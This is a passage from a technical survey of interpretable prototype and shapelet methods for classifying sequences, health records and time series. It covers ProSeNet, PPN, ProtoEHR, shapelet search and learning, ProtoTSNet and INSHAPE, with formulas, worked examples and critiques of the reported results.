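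Proteins are chains of amino acids. Biologists write them as strings of letters, one letter for each of the 20 kinds of amino acid, and group them into families with a common ancestor. The model had 200 prototypes and learned from 62,000 sequences. Its accuracy was 0.4 points below that of the bidirectional LSTM. This gap is twice the standard deviation of either model's accuracy over ten splits, so the prototype layer probably lowers accuracy slightly here. In one published example, a prototype has a weight of 5.95 for its family. If no other prototype contributed, a protein identical to it would get a probability of only about 0.79 for that family, because each of the other 99 families would have a logit of zero.

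### How many prototypes are enough

Ming and Qu retrained the model with different numbers of prototypes. Accuracy rose steeply at first, then flattened beyond about 40 prototypes on Yelp and about 100 on the proteins. The protein figure equals the number of families, so one prototype per family gives most of the achievable accuracy. Yelp has at most five classes, so 40 prototypes mean at least eight per class, presumably because reviews expressing the same opinion vary much more than proteins in the same family. Ming and Qu recommend starting with one prototype per class and adding more until accuracy stops improving noticeably, because a long list is hard to read.

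The diversity term improved accuracy on the protein data for every number of prototypes tested, but on Yelp it helped only when there were many prototypes. In a Yelp model with 100 prototypes and no diversity term, most prototypes had nearly the same pattern of similarities across the test reviews, so a user would have seen the same reason for a prediction several times. With the term, different reviews activated different prototypes.

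*Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) warns that ProSeNet may suit only short sequences, because the computation needed to train it grows with the square of their length. This growth comes from an optional search that shortens the displayed prototypes. Ming and Qu ran the search on proteins, whose prototypes averaged about 275 amino acids before shortening, so the limit is less strict than the paper suggests.

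### Health records: from votes to borrowed information

Later researchers applied prototypes mainly to health records, and most of them dropped the simple sum of similarities. *Predict and Interpret Health Risk using EHR through Typical Patients* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) still used recurrent encoders, one for each laboratory value or other indicator. Its model, PPN, clusters the training patients by embedding and takes the patient nearest to each cluster centre as a prototype. It repeats the clustering periodically during training. A separation term penalises prototypes that are closer than a minimum distance, as ProSeNet's diversity term does, but without squaring the shortfall.

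Yu and colleagues argue that similarities alone discard too much of the patient's own record. PPN therefore uses the similarity $s_k$ to prototype $k$ to reweight features of that record. If its one-layer output network is linear, the logit is

$$z = b + \sum_{k} s_k\, u_k(\mathbf{x})$$

where $b$ is a constant and $u_k(\mathbf{x})$ depends on the patient's record $\mathbf{x}$. In ProSeNet the corresponding factor is a fixed weight, so a prototype always counts towards the same classes. In PPN, resembling the same earlier patient may raise the risk for one person and lower it for another, and the similarity alone does not show which.

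The researchers also tested a version that predicts from the similarities alone. The table gives PR AUC for kidney patients, sepsis in intensive care, and deaths in hospital in MIMIC-III. GRASP is an earlier model that also draws on similar patients.

| Model | Kidney disease | Sepsis | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | 0.733 | 0.774 | 0.525 |
| PPN, similarities alone | 0.671 | 0.784 | 0.473 |
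| PPN | 0.760 | 0.801 | 0.542 |

The version closest to ProSeNet lost a lot of accuracy on two of the three datasets. But it used only 6, 16 and 8 prototypes on the three datasets, far fewer than the 100 or 200 in ProSeNet's tests on events, text and proteins. It lost the least accuracy on the dataset where it used 16, so part of the loss may come from having too few similarities to predict from.

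The published descriptions of PPN's typical kidney patients also raise doubts. Typical patient 5 is an 81-year-old woman who did not die in the period concerned, but the group of patients most similar to patient 5 is 78% male and has a mortality of 76%. Either the two tables number the patients differently, or she does not represent her group and her record would mislead a doctor who relied on it.

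*ProtoEHR* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the recurrent encoder with a transformer, which uses attention to relate all of a patient's hospital visits to one another instead of processing them one by one. Like ProSeNet, it keeps only the output at the last position, here the latest visit. It has separate prototypes for medical codes, visits and patients, and also uses a network of links that a language model proposed between medical codes.

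Attention then mixes the prototypes into the final representation of the patient. Because a linear layer follows, the published equations still allow an additive reading:

$$z = b + \sum_{j} \alpha_j(\mathbf{x})\, u_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j(\mathbf{x}) = 1$$

Here $j$ runs over the prototypes of all three levels, $u_j$ is the score that prototype $j$ contributes, and $\alpha_j$ is its share of the attention. The shares sum to 1 even for a patient unlike anyone in the training data, whereas ProSeNet's similarities for that patient would be close to zero.

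Cai and colleagues report the attention shares but not their products with the scores. For length of stay, one prototype's share rises from 0.0034 for the shortest stays to 0.62 for the longest. To find out what this prototype stands for, they list the most frequent codes among the 300 patients for whom its share is highest. These codes include surgical complications and heart operations. They suggest that clinicians could use this to find conditions that may have made a patient worse. But the codes describe a group and do not show what happened to any one patient. The prototype also corresponds to no actual patient, because there is no projection.

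In predicting deaths on MIMIC-IV, a newer and larger hospital database, the full model had a PR AUC of 17.0 (standard deviation 3.3). Removing the prototypes for codes, visits or patients lowered it to 16.1, 13.5 or 13.6 respectively, while removing the links between codes lowered it to 8.9. No ablation replaced the transformer with a recurrent encoder, so the experiments do not measure how much the transformer contributes.

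Other models use prototypes mainly to improve the embeddings. *PRISM* (2023) draws on similar patients to compensate for missing entries in a record. In *Robust Prototype-Driven Patient Representation Enhancement for Disease Prediction* (2025), Yuan, Jing and colleagues try to separate diseases while preserving the differences between patients with the same disease.

### System logs, business processes and click streams

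In *Seeing the Needle in the Haystack*, Wong, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for faults in computer logs, where an operator may know that something went wrong within a period but not which entry recorded it. Their encoder is a two-layer transformer, and the prototypes represent typical patterns of log entries. If an entry's highest similarity to any prototype is $m$, the model computes $1-m$ as a sign that the entry may be abnormal. Dissimilarity to every prototype therefore counts as evidence of an abnormality, which ProSeNet's sum cannot express.

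The prototypes have only a secondary role in the decision. The classifier receives three summary statistics of the similarities along with the transformer's output, and attention selects the suspicious entries. Wong and colleagues test the attention during training by blanking out the entry with the most attention and penalising the model if its confidence hardly falls. The model had the best F1 scores on all three log collections, from 0.930 to 0.997, but these scores measure whether it flags the right period, not whether a person can follow its reasons.

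Other work on event sequences uses transformers instead of recurrent networks, and some of it explains predictions without prototypes. *HT-Transformer* (2025) describes pretrained transformers as a prominent trend in the field, and *SOHET* applies one to fraud detection with 17 types of event. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) explains a transformer's predictions by estimating how much each entry in a patient's timeline mattered, without referring to earlier patients.

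Recent work still uses recurrent encoders. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) train an LSTM to output a short explanation with each prediction. They believe it is the first self-explaining network in that field, which suggests they knew of no prototype model there. Ming and Qu also named click streams as a typical kind of event sequence, but prototype networks for them are hard to find. *Machine Learning to Predict Digital Frustration from Clickstream Data* (2025) describes earlier work that includes clustering of similar users and several recurrent networks.

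## Shapelets, the subsequences that separate classes of time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a heartbeat recording or the path of a moving hand. A shapelet is a short subsequence that helps tell classes of time series apart by how closely it matches the most similar part of each series. It serves as a reference case that needs no encoder, because a classifier compares it directly with the measurements.

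Ye and Keogh (2009) introduced shapelets in *Time Series Shapelets* using the leaves of two plants that people often confuse, the stinging nettle and the false nettle. They turned the outline of each leaf into a series of numbers. Comparing whole outlines worked little better than guessing, because insect bites and varying stem lengths hid the subtle differences between the species. The shapelet they found covers the place where the stem meets the leaf, which it does at nearly a right angle in the stinging nettle and at a much shallower angle in the false nettle.

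### The distance from a shapelet to a series

A shapelet $S$ with $l$ points fits into a series $T$ with $m$ points at $m-l+1$ positions. The distance between them is the smallest difference over all these windows:

$$d(S,T) = \min_{j} \sum_{i=1}^{l} (T_{j+i-1} - S_i)^2$$

Take the shapelet (1, 4, 2) and the series (0, 1, 0, 2, 5, 3, 1), which has five windows.

| Window | Squared differences | Sum |
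|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 + 9 + 4 | 14 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0 + 16 + 0 | 16 |
| 0, 2, 5 | 1 + 4 + 9 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 16 + 1 + 1 | 18 |

The distance is 3, and the best match is the peak that starts at the fourth point. The same peak would match equally well anywhere else in the series. A flatter series, (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1), has a distance of 11, so a threshold of 7 would separate the two. Ye and Keogh's leaf classifier works the same way, labeling a leaf a false nettle if the distance between the shapelet and any window of the leaf's outline is less than 5.1.

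### Searching the training data

Ye and Keogh take their candidate shapelets from the training series. Trace, a small dataset they use as an example, has 200 series of 275 points. Each series contains 37,401 subsequences of three points or more, which makes 7,480,200 candidates in total. Comparing every candidate with every series would take about three days. The computation grows with the square of the number of series and the cube of their length.

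For each candidate, the algorithm sorts the training series by distance and looks for the threshold that best separates the classes. It scores a threshold by information gain, the reduction in entropy when the threshold splits the dataset $D$ into $D_1$ and $D_2$:

$$\text{Gain} = H(D) - \frac{|D_1|}{|D|}H(D_1) - \frac{|D_2|}{|D|}H(D_2), \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of class $c$, and the entropy $H$ is zero for a group with only one class. In Ye and Keogh's example, six series belong to class A and four to class B, which gives an entropy of 0.673. With a good candidate, five A series fall on the near side of the threshold and the sixth falls on the far side with all four B series, so the gain is 0.423.

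Two shortcuts avoid most of the computation without changing the result. First, the algorithm stops adding up a window's squared differences once the sum reaches the smallest total so far. In the table above, it would abandon the last window after the first difference, because 16 is already more than 3. Second, it can drop a candidate before measuring its distance to every series. Suppose it has measured five of the ten series for another candidate. Even if the remaining five fall wherever they help most, the gain is at most 0.291. Since this is below 0.423, the algorithm can skip the other five distances. On simulated lightning data, the full search took about five days for 160 series. Abandoning windows early halved the time, dropping candidates cut it by a factor of more than 100, and both together made the search about 1,000 times faster.

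The classifier is a decision tree with a shapelet and a threshold at each branching point. On Gun-Point, a dataset of hand movements in which an actor either draws a gun or only mimes it, one shapelet was enough for 93.3% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance. The shapelet is a small dip near the end of the movement. Without a gun, the actor's hand drops slightly too far and she corrects it, whereas with a gun she lowers her hand more carefully, feeling for the holster. Because the classifier detects the overshoot rather than the gun, it might well label a careful person without a gun as armed. A user can discover this weakness by looking at the shapelet, but not from the accuracy alone.

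### Distances as features for any classifier

A decision tree is easy to read but often less accurate than other classifiers. *A Shapelet Transform for Time Series Classification* (Lines, Davis and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates the search for shapelets from the classifier. It collects the $k$ best shapelets in a single pass, leaving out any that overlap a better one from the same series. It then replaces every series with its distances to these $k$ shapelets, which any standard classifier can use as features.

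On 26 datasets, an ordinary decision tree with these features did about as well as the original shapelet tree. More powerful classifiers did better. Among eight methods, a linear support vector machine had the best average rank, 2.8, while the shapelet tree had 6.3. On Gun-Point, the support vector machine reached 100% accuracy. A reimplementation of the shapelet tree reached 89.3%, four points less than Ye and Keogh had reported.

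The gain in accuracy makes the explanation longer. By default, Lines and colleagues kept half as many shapelets as each series has readings, so a single yes-or-no question became a weighted sum of many distances:

$$z = b + \sum_{k} w_k\, d_k$$

Like ProSeNet's logit, this sum splits exactly into one contribution per reference case. But a distance has no upper limit, so a shapelet that matches nothing in the series can dominate the score, as distant prototypes did in the digit model of Li and colleagues. The tslearn software library's guide *Shapelets* describes a shapelet as present in a series if the distance is small enough, but a linear classifier has no such cut-off.

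Shapelets also suit some problems much better than others. A support vector machine using shapelets classified 98.9% of a set of face outlines correctly, against 81.8% for dynamic time warping. On the Adiac dataset, its accuracy was only 31.2%, against 61.1%. Even so, an ensemble of classifiers built on the transform was the second most accurate method in a large 2017 comparison, according to *Time series classification for varying length series* (2019).

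Lines and colleagues also rescale all windows to the same average and spread before comparing them. The windows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 10, 0) then become identical, which helps if only the shape matters. A reader who overlays the original curves would see one peak ten times as tall as the other and might think the match is an error.

Good accuracy does not show that a shapelet is the one pattern that defines a class. In *Ultra-Fast Shapelets for Time Series Classification*, Wistuba, Grabocka and Schmidt-Thieme (2015) chose subsequences at random instead of searching for them, and their method predicted as well as established ones. If many different sets of shapelets predict equally well, a set explains how its own classifier decides but may not tell an expert much about the classes.

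### Learning shapelets by gradient descent

In *Learning Time-Series Shapelets* (2014), Grabocka and three colleagues proposed another way to avoid the search. Their method treats the points of a shapelet as adjustable numbers and trains them together with a linear classifier. They reported significantly better results than 13 other methods across 28 datasets.

Gradient descent has to know how a small change in a shapelet affects the distance, and the minimum over windows changes abruptly when another window becomes the best match. Grabocka, in *Time-series Classification*, a set of lecture slides, replaces it with a soft minimum. If $D_j$ is the mean squared difference at window $j$, the soft minimum is

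$$\hat{M} = \frac{\sum_j D_j\, e^{\alpha D_j}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha D_j}}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

This is a weighted average in which small distances count most. In the earlier example, the mean squared differences are the sums in the table divided by 3, and the smallest is 1. With $\alpha = -1$ the soft minimum is 1.26, and with $\alpha = -100$, the default in the pyts library, it is practically 1. *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series* (2020) argues that the soft version is unnecessary, because the true minimum has a gradient almost everywhere. With either minimum, the computation needed for training grows with the square of the series length instead of the cube.

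The training objective consists of the classification error and a penalty on large weights. Neither term keeps a shapelet close to real data. As an extreme example, take a one-point shapelet and two classes, where every series in class A is constant at 1 and every series in class B is constant at 2. A shapelet at 1 has squared distances of 0 and 1 to the two classes, a gap of 1. A shapelet at −2 has squared distances of 9 and 16, a gap of 7. With the larger gap, the classifier can separate the classes using a smaller weight, which reduces the penalty. Training can therefore move the shapelet so far from the data that it no longer resembles either class.

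Grabocka's slides show two shapelets changing during training on the Gun-Point dataset. One starts as a shallow curve within about 0.3 of zero and ranges from about −2 to 1 after 800 rounds. Such a curve may separate the classes well without occurring in any recording.

Learned shapelets have the same display problem as neural prototypes. An analyst can plot a learned shapelet because it is in the same units as the signal, whereas a prototype vector can't be plotted directly. But if the plot resembles no real movement, the analyst may not be able to interpret it. Showing the nearest training window instead would be display-only matching, since the model still computes with the learned curve.

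### What a person can check by eye

Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) point out that *ProtoTSNet* uses "prototype" for part of a series, while other work uses it for a whole one. A *ProtoTSNet* prototype differs more clearly from a shapelet in where the comparison takes place.

| | Shapelet from the training data | Learned shapelet | Neural prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Windows of the raw signal | Windows of the raw signal | Embeddings |
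| Covers | A short stretch | A short stretch | The whole series in ProSeNet, a part in some later networks |
| Occurs in the training data | Always | Not necessarily | As an embedding, after projection |
| Can a person check the match? | Yes, by laying one curve over the other | Yes, though the curve may look unfamiliar | Only the steps after the encoder |

A reader can recalculate a shapelet's distance from the plotted values, but cannot do the same for a similarity in ProSeNet.

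Point-by-point distance is transparent, but it scores a slightly slower version of the same movement as a poor match, while an encoder can learn to ignore the change in speed. Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl call shapelets directly interpretable, but add that shapelet methods can be slow and produce very large sets of features.

A list of best matches also leaves out their order. *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested methods on synthetic series with one upward and one downward peak, where the class depended only on which came first. Both classes contain both peaks, so each peak has about the same distance to every series. With shapelets as long as one peak, four methods scored between 52% and 53%, close to chance. They also failed when the class depended on the gap between the peaks. Shapelets long enough to span both peaks can solve these tasks, but they no longer show which part of the curve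 matters.

### ShapeNet and other shapelet networks

In recordings with several signals, candidate shapelets differ in length and come from different signals, so a point-by-point distance cannot compare them all. ShapeNet, which Li, Choi and colleagues presented in 2021, uses a convolutional encoder to turn candidates of any length into embeddings of the same size. Training moves the embeddings of similar candidates closer together and those of dissimilar candidates further apart. ShapeNet then clusters the embeddings, selects representative candidates as shapelets, and passes the resulting features to a support vector machine. A person can look at the selected shapelets, but cannot tell from the curves why the encoder grouped certain candidates together.

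Later models moved further from the original idea. SVP-T feeds subsequences and their positions to a transformer. ShapeConv treats the filters of a convolutional network as shapelets and adds a training term to keep them recognisable. SBM returns to a simple classifier on shapelet distances, and InterpGN combines it with a deep network that it relies on when SBM's confidence is low. SoftShape weights segments by importance instead of discarding the less important ones. *DE3S* (2025) uses a similar idea to classify patients from medical recordings before the series is complete.

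Lee and colleagues' own model, INSHAPE, has no fixed set of shapelets. An algorithm first cuts each series where its behaviour changes. A small transformer then selects which segments to keep, and the model sets all other points to zero. InceptionTime, a strong convolutional classifier, predicts the class from the remaining segments, which serve as the explanation.

The researchers reran earlier models on two standard collections, the UCR archive of 128 single-signal datasets and the UEA archive of 30 multi-signal datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last two models process the whole series through a deep network, so they are the less interpretable comparison.

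| Model | UCR | UEA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned shapelets (2014) | 62.62 | 71.50 |
| ShapeNet | 72.13 | 63.06 |
| SVP-T | 70.18 | 67.83 |
| ShapeConv | 74.79 | 66.55 |
| SBM | 73.75 | 72.77 |
| SoftShape, important segments only | 78.20 | not tested |
| INSHAPE | 84.05 | 74.29 |
| InterpGN, whole series | 79.88 | not tested |
| SoftShape, whole series | 84.00 | not tested |

On series with a single signal, INSHAPE matches the full version of SoftShape, so hiding part of a series need not reduce accuracy. The main comparison omits InceptionTime on unmasked series, which would show most directly how masking affects accuracy. On series with several signals, INSHAPE's advantage is small. It did at least as well as SBM on 16 of the 30 datasets. ShapeNet, although designed for series with several signals, scored below the learned shapelets of 2014. For the UCR data, Lee and colleagues followed the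 SoftShape researchers in using 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so the UCR figures are not comparable with results on the archive's standard split.

They also tested how much a short explanation leaves out. When SBM could use only the three shapelets with the largest weights, its UCR accuracy fell from 73.8% to 42.2%. Part of this drop is expected, because three shapelets can hardly distinguish many classes. Still, a reader who saw only these three would miss much of what the model relies on, as with the three prototypes that ProSeNet displayed for the Yelp review. Plotting all of SBM's shapelets wouldn't solve this, because together they cover 98% of the average series.

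INSHAPE keeps an average of 2.4 non-overlapping segments per series, but these cover 49% of the series, so the explanation often only narrows the evidence to about half of it. The gaps may carry information too. If the model learned to remove the shapes typical of one class, the classifier could recognise that class by what is missing, and the display would not show those shapes. An ablation on 18 UCR datasets suggests that this is possible. With the coarsest segmentation, average accuracy was still 79.0%, although the model kept an average of only 0.94 segments per series. It must therefore have kept none for some series and predicted their class from a blank input.

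To summarise a whole dataset, Lee and colleagues cluster the kept segments and show the average curve of each cluster. They call these averages faithful because a classifier given them in place of the original segments still reaches 81.5% on 18 UCR datasets. The figure with the original segments is 86.8% in their ablations, so the average curves lose some detail that the model uses.

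## Prototype networks for time series

Prototype networks for time series compare embeddings rather than raw curves, so their prototypes can't be plotted directly as shapelets can. Some networks train a decoder to turn a prototype into a curve. Others show the real recording, or the segment of a recording, whose embedding is closest to the prototype.

### Decoded heartbeats and breaths

In *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (2019), Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues adapted Li and colleagues' digit model to medical signals. They fed each waveform to an autoencoder as an image, because clinicians also judge these signals by eye. Each prototype represents a whole recording, and the decoder turns it into an image of a waveform.

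Two of their three datasets come from preterm infants, who often have spells of slow heartbeat (bradycardia) or interrupted breathing (apnea). One contains 2,111 electrocardiogram (ECG) segments, each a 15-second recording of the heart's electrical activity, and the other contains 5,347 one-minute breathing signals. The third has 2,000 recordings of four people speaking the digits zero to nine.

In the ECG task, the label depends only on heart rate. A rate above 100 beats per minute is normal, 80 to 100 is mild bradycardia, and anything lower is moderate or severe. A short program that measures the gaps between beats could assign these labels. This simple rule makes the prototypes easy to check, since a prototype of a severe case must contain long gaps. However, results on this task are a poor guide to how the method would perform on diagnoses that follow no simple rule. Gee and colleagues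 discarded recordings without clearly visible heartbeats or breaths, so the accuracy figures apply to fairly clean signals.

Handwritten digits form separate clusters, and the prototypes of the original model spread out over them. When classes overlap, as they do here, the prototypes tend to drift towards extreme cases and leave the region between the classes poorly covered. The researchers therefore added a diversity loss:

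$$\mathrm{PDL} = \frac{1}{\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i>j}\|\mathbf{p}_i-\mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2\right)+\epsilon}$$

The sum averages the squared distance between each of the $m$ prototypes and the closest other prototype. The penalty is about 1.44 when that average is 2, 0.43 when it is 10, and 0.22 when it is 100, so the term keeps pushing prototypes apart even when they are already far apart, whereas ProSeNet's diversity term stops at a threshold. The printed formula works only for averages above 1, because below that the logarithm is negative and the term lowers the loss instead of raising it.

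The table shows accuracy for different weights of this term. The neighbour score measures how diverse the prototypes are. It is 1 if all ten have different nearest training recordings, and 0.94 if two of them share the same one.

| Weight of the term | ECG accuracy | ECG neighbour score | Breathing accuracy | Breathing neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% ± 0.1 | 0.83 | 81.4% ± 3.6 | 0.96 |
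| 500 | 92.7% ± 1.0 | 0.86 | 82.3% ± 3.8 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 92.4% ± 1.3 | 0.87 | 77.1% ± 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 93.1% ± 0.4 | 0.90 | 80.2% ± 2.5 | 0.97 |

On the ECG data, the largest weight improved both accuracy and diversity. On the breathing data, the most accurate setting had slightly less diverse prototypes than the model without the term. Gee and colleagues report 82.3% accuracy and a perfect neighbour score for the breathing data, but these come from different settings. They also report results from the training epoch with the highest test accuracy, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. For spoken digits, accuracy was similar to the original model's or slightly better.

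The ECG prototypes show patterns that a heart rate alone would not. Among those for the moderate and severe class, one has gaps that lengthen from beat to beat, and another has a single sudden pause. But using more prototypes made the classifier more accurate and the decoded pictures, which were nearly perfect with few prototypes, noisy. In a noisy picture, a doctor cannot tell whether a small spike comes from the heartbeat or the decoder. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) explains a classification by showing what would have to change in the signal. It avoids the decoder problem by using actual recordings as prototypes, each the most central one in its cluster.

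### Parts of a series in ProtoTSNet

ProtoTSNet, from Małkus and colleagues, adapts ProtoPNet to time series. Its prototypes represent segments of a series, just as ProtoPNet's represent image patches.

The encoder makes several copies of the recording, usually 32, and blanks out random channels in each. With ten channels and a setting of 0.5, every copy keeps five. A separate small convolutional network turns each copy into one series of the same length as the input. A layer of weights $w_{ij}$ then mixes the 32 series at each time step into 32 new ones. The encoder keeps the channels apart at first because different sensors may be largely unrelated, unlike the colour channels of a photograph, and a noisy sensor could otherwise affect every feature.

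A prototype is a block of $L$ consecutive time steps in this encoded series. The prototype layer slides each prototype along the encoded input, measures similarity at each position with ProtoPNet's formula, and keeps the highest value. A linear layer turns these values into class scores.

Since the encoded series has the same number of steps as the signal, step 30 of one corresponds to step 30 of the other. After projection, each prototype is the encoding of a known stretch of a training recording, and the display colours that stretch. But every encoded step also depends on the time steps around it, its receptive field. For $n$ convolutional layers with filters of width $k$ that move one step at a time, the receptive field is $1+n(k-1)$ steps wide, and a prototype of length $L$ depends on

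$$L + n(k-1)$$

steps of the signal. With three layers of width 7, for example, a prototype of 20 steps depends on 38. If the display coloured only the 20, it would leave out almost half of what can affect the match.

Every prototype covers all channels. To show which ones matter, Małkus and colleagues calculate an importance for each channel $m$:

$$I_m = \sum_{j}\left|\sum_{i}\delta_{im}\,w_{ij}\right|$$

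Here $\delta_{im}$ is 1 if copy $i$ contains the channel and 0 otherwise. The formula gives each channel one importance score for the whole model, so a channel that matters for only one class gets the same score in the display of every prototype. The formula can also miss a channel's influence. If two copies contain the channel and have weights of 0.8 and −0.8, their contributions cancel, although the two small networks may extract different features from it. Conversely, a useless channel can gain importance from useful channels in the same copies, and the researchers warn that scores become too high when each copy keeps many channels.

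Training begins with 50 epochs in which the encoder learns to reconstruct the recordings as part of an autoencoder, after which the decoder is no longer needed. In the warm-up that follows, only the prototypes and the mixing weights change. The model then goes through four cycles, each consisting of training all parts together, projecting the prototypes onto training data, and readjusting the linear layer.

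The clustering loss pulls at least one stretch of every training series towards a prototype of its own class, and the separation loss pushes stretches away from prototypes of other classes. The paper prints a minus sign both in the separation loss and in its weight. These would cancel and pull series towards prototypes of other classes, so the program presumably uses only one. In the linear layer, a prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others. Unlike ProSeNet, the model allows negative weights, though a penalty discourages them.

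### Results on 30 datasets

Małkus and colleagues compared ProtoTSNet with seven other methods on the UEA archive. A lower average rank is better.

| Method | Type | Average rank | Best or tied for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | Black box | 2.73 | 12 |
| LITEMVTime | Network explained afterwards | 3.03 | 11 |
| ProtoTSNet | Prototypes | 3.90 | 3 |
| TapNet | Weighted class means | 4.33 | 3 |
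| Shapelets | Shapelet distances, rotation forest | 4.43 | 3 |
| PETSC | Frequent patterns | 5.30 | 0 |
| MTEX-CNN | Network explained afterwards | 5.73 | 1 |
| XCM | Network explained afterwards | 6.00 | 0 |

ProtoTSNet ranks first among the three methods with built-in explanations, ahead of shapelets and PETSC, but its lead over shapelets depends on how the ranking treats missing results. The shapelet method exceeded the available computing resources on five datasets and received the lowest rank on those. On the 25 datasets both methods completed, shapelets were more accurate on 13 and ProtoTSNet on 11, with one tie. With eight methods and 30 datasets, the paper's significance test requires a gap of about 1.9 in average rank, so neither ProtoTSNet's lead over shapelets nor its difference from ROCKET is significant.

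The differences on individual datasets are much larger. ProtoTSNet reached 68.8% on DuckDuckGeese, where the next best method reached 52.0%. On EthanolConcentration, which has four classes, it reached only 29.4%, while shapelets reached 75.7%. Because results vary this much between datasets, anyone choosing a method for an application needs to compare the options on data from that application.

The special encoder makes the channel scores possible, which is a stronger argument for it than accuracy. With pretraining, it had the best average rank among four variants (1.90), but an ordinary encoder without pretraining came second (2.33), and the difference was not significant. On EigenWorms, the ordinary encoder was much more accurate (57.7% against 38.9%).

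The researchers chose the prototype length for each dataset by cross-validation. On ten of the 30 datasets, the best length was the whole series. On those datasets, the explanation no longer singles out part of the series, and ProtoTSNet works as a whole-series model like that of Gee and colleagues, but without a decoder.

### Hand movements and prototypes of the wrong class

Libras is a dataset of hand movements from Brazilian sign language. It has 15 classes with 24 recordings each, and each recording gives the horizontal and vertical position of a hand at 45 moments. Małkus and colleagues drew the prototypes as paths on a plane, with the prototypical segment in blue. One prototype is a single arch, and another is a short zigzag. For this display they used two prototypes per class instead of ten, which lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 85.6%.

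They also measured how often the most similar prototype belongs to the correct class. For the test recordings $D_c$ of class $c$, with similarity $s_i$ to prototype $i$ and $P_c$ as the set of prototypes of that class, this correct-class prototype usage is

$$\mathrm{CCPU}(c) = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_i s_i(x) \in P_c\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The median over the classes was 90%, averaged over five runs. But the value for class 7 was only 0.40, and for class 2 it was 0.08. A user who looked up the most similar prototype for a movement of class 2 would nearly always see a movement of some other class.

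The mean over the 15 classes is 81%, below the accuracy of 85.6%. If the test set has equally many recordings of each class, at least 4% of recordings therefore get the right label even though their most similar prototype belongs to a wrong class. This is possible because the linear layer adds up all the similarities, some with negative weights. A stronger penalty removed almost all negative weights and made the explanations simpler, but accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 88.3% for the weakest penalty tested.

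The two prototypes of a class may also be nearly identical. In some classes, both cover almost the same stretch of the same training recording, and the training objective has no term to prevent this.

### ProSeNet's heartbeats and the cardiologists' check

Ming and Qu tested ProSeNet on single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection, using about 87,000 beats for training and 21,000 for testing. The beats fall into five groups, including normal beats and those that start in the wrong part of the heart. The model began with 30 prototypes, and 23 remained after the researchers removed those with very small weights.

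| Model | Accuracy | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet, bidirectional LSTM | 97.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 98.0% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Residual convolutional network | 97.5% | 86.3% | 90.0% |

Precision is the share of beats assigned to a group that belong to it, and recall is the share of a group's beats that the model finds. ProSeNet and the plain LSTM differ by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but ProSeNet's average precision is five points lower and its average recall about three points higher. It apparently finds more of the rarer beats but also raises more false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how harmful a missed beat is compared with an unnecessary check.

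The published prototypes include a junctional escape beat, with a long flat line where a beat is missing, and a premature contraction of the lower heart chambers. Ming and Qu write that two independent cardiologists verified that the model had learned meaningful representations, but they give no scores and do not describe what the cardiologists saw or were asked.

Projection makes this check fairly easy to pass because it makes every prototype an actual heartbeat from the dataset. At least two cardiologists had labelled each beat in that dataset, so a cardiologist would probably recognise a randomly chosen beat as a valid example too. The check supports the claim that the displayed beats are medically recognisable. Testing whether the similarities are also meaningful would require asking cardiologists which of several prototypes best matches a new beat, without showing them the model's answer.

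### Prototypes for separate signals

ProtoTSNet can show which stretch of time matters but gives only a global score for each channel. The earlier model of Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl separates the channels but doesn't show which stretch of time matters. It has a separate LSTM and set of prototypes for each channel. Similarity is the inverse of distance, so it has no upper limit and rises from 10 to 100 when the distance falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A second prototype layer then compares the similarities from all channels with typical combinations, such as a fast oscillation in the first channel and a slow one in the second.

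Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl tested this on simulated data with three informative signals and one of pure noise. Each informative signal had four possible patterns, and each combination of patterns was its own class, giving $4^3 = 64$ classes. The model classified all test recordings correctly and learned one prototype for each pattern and each combination. For the noise signal, the combinations had low and nearly equal values. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had set the number of combinations to 64 in advance.

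They also used recordings from a wrist sensor worn by people who walked, ran, sawed or imitated an epileptic seizure. Accuracy was 94%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The prototypes showed that imitated seizures have two typical patterns in the first signal and that one of them also occurs in sawing, so this signal is less useful for telling the two activities apart. ProtoTSNet's single importance score per channel could not show this. But each prototype covers the whole signal, so the explanation does not show when the pattern occurs.

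### PDFTime and prototypes as moving averages

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*, introduced PDFTime, which combines a convolutional network and a transformer with several prototypes per class. Gradient descent trains the encoder but leaves the prototypes alone. Instead, each prototype moves a little towards a weighted mean $\tilde{\mathbf{p}}$ of the current training examples from its class:

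$$\mathbf{p} \leftarrow \gamma\,\mathbf{p} + (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{\mathbf{p}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, each step moves a prototype 1% of the way toward a mean of the examples, weighted by their similarity to the prototype. Because there is no projection, the prototypes need not match any real recording.

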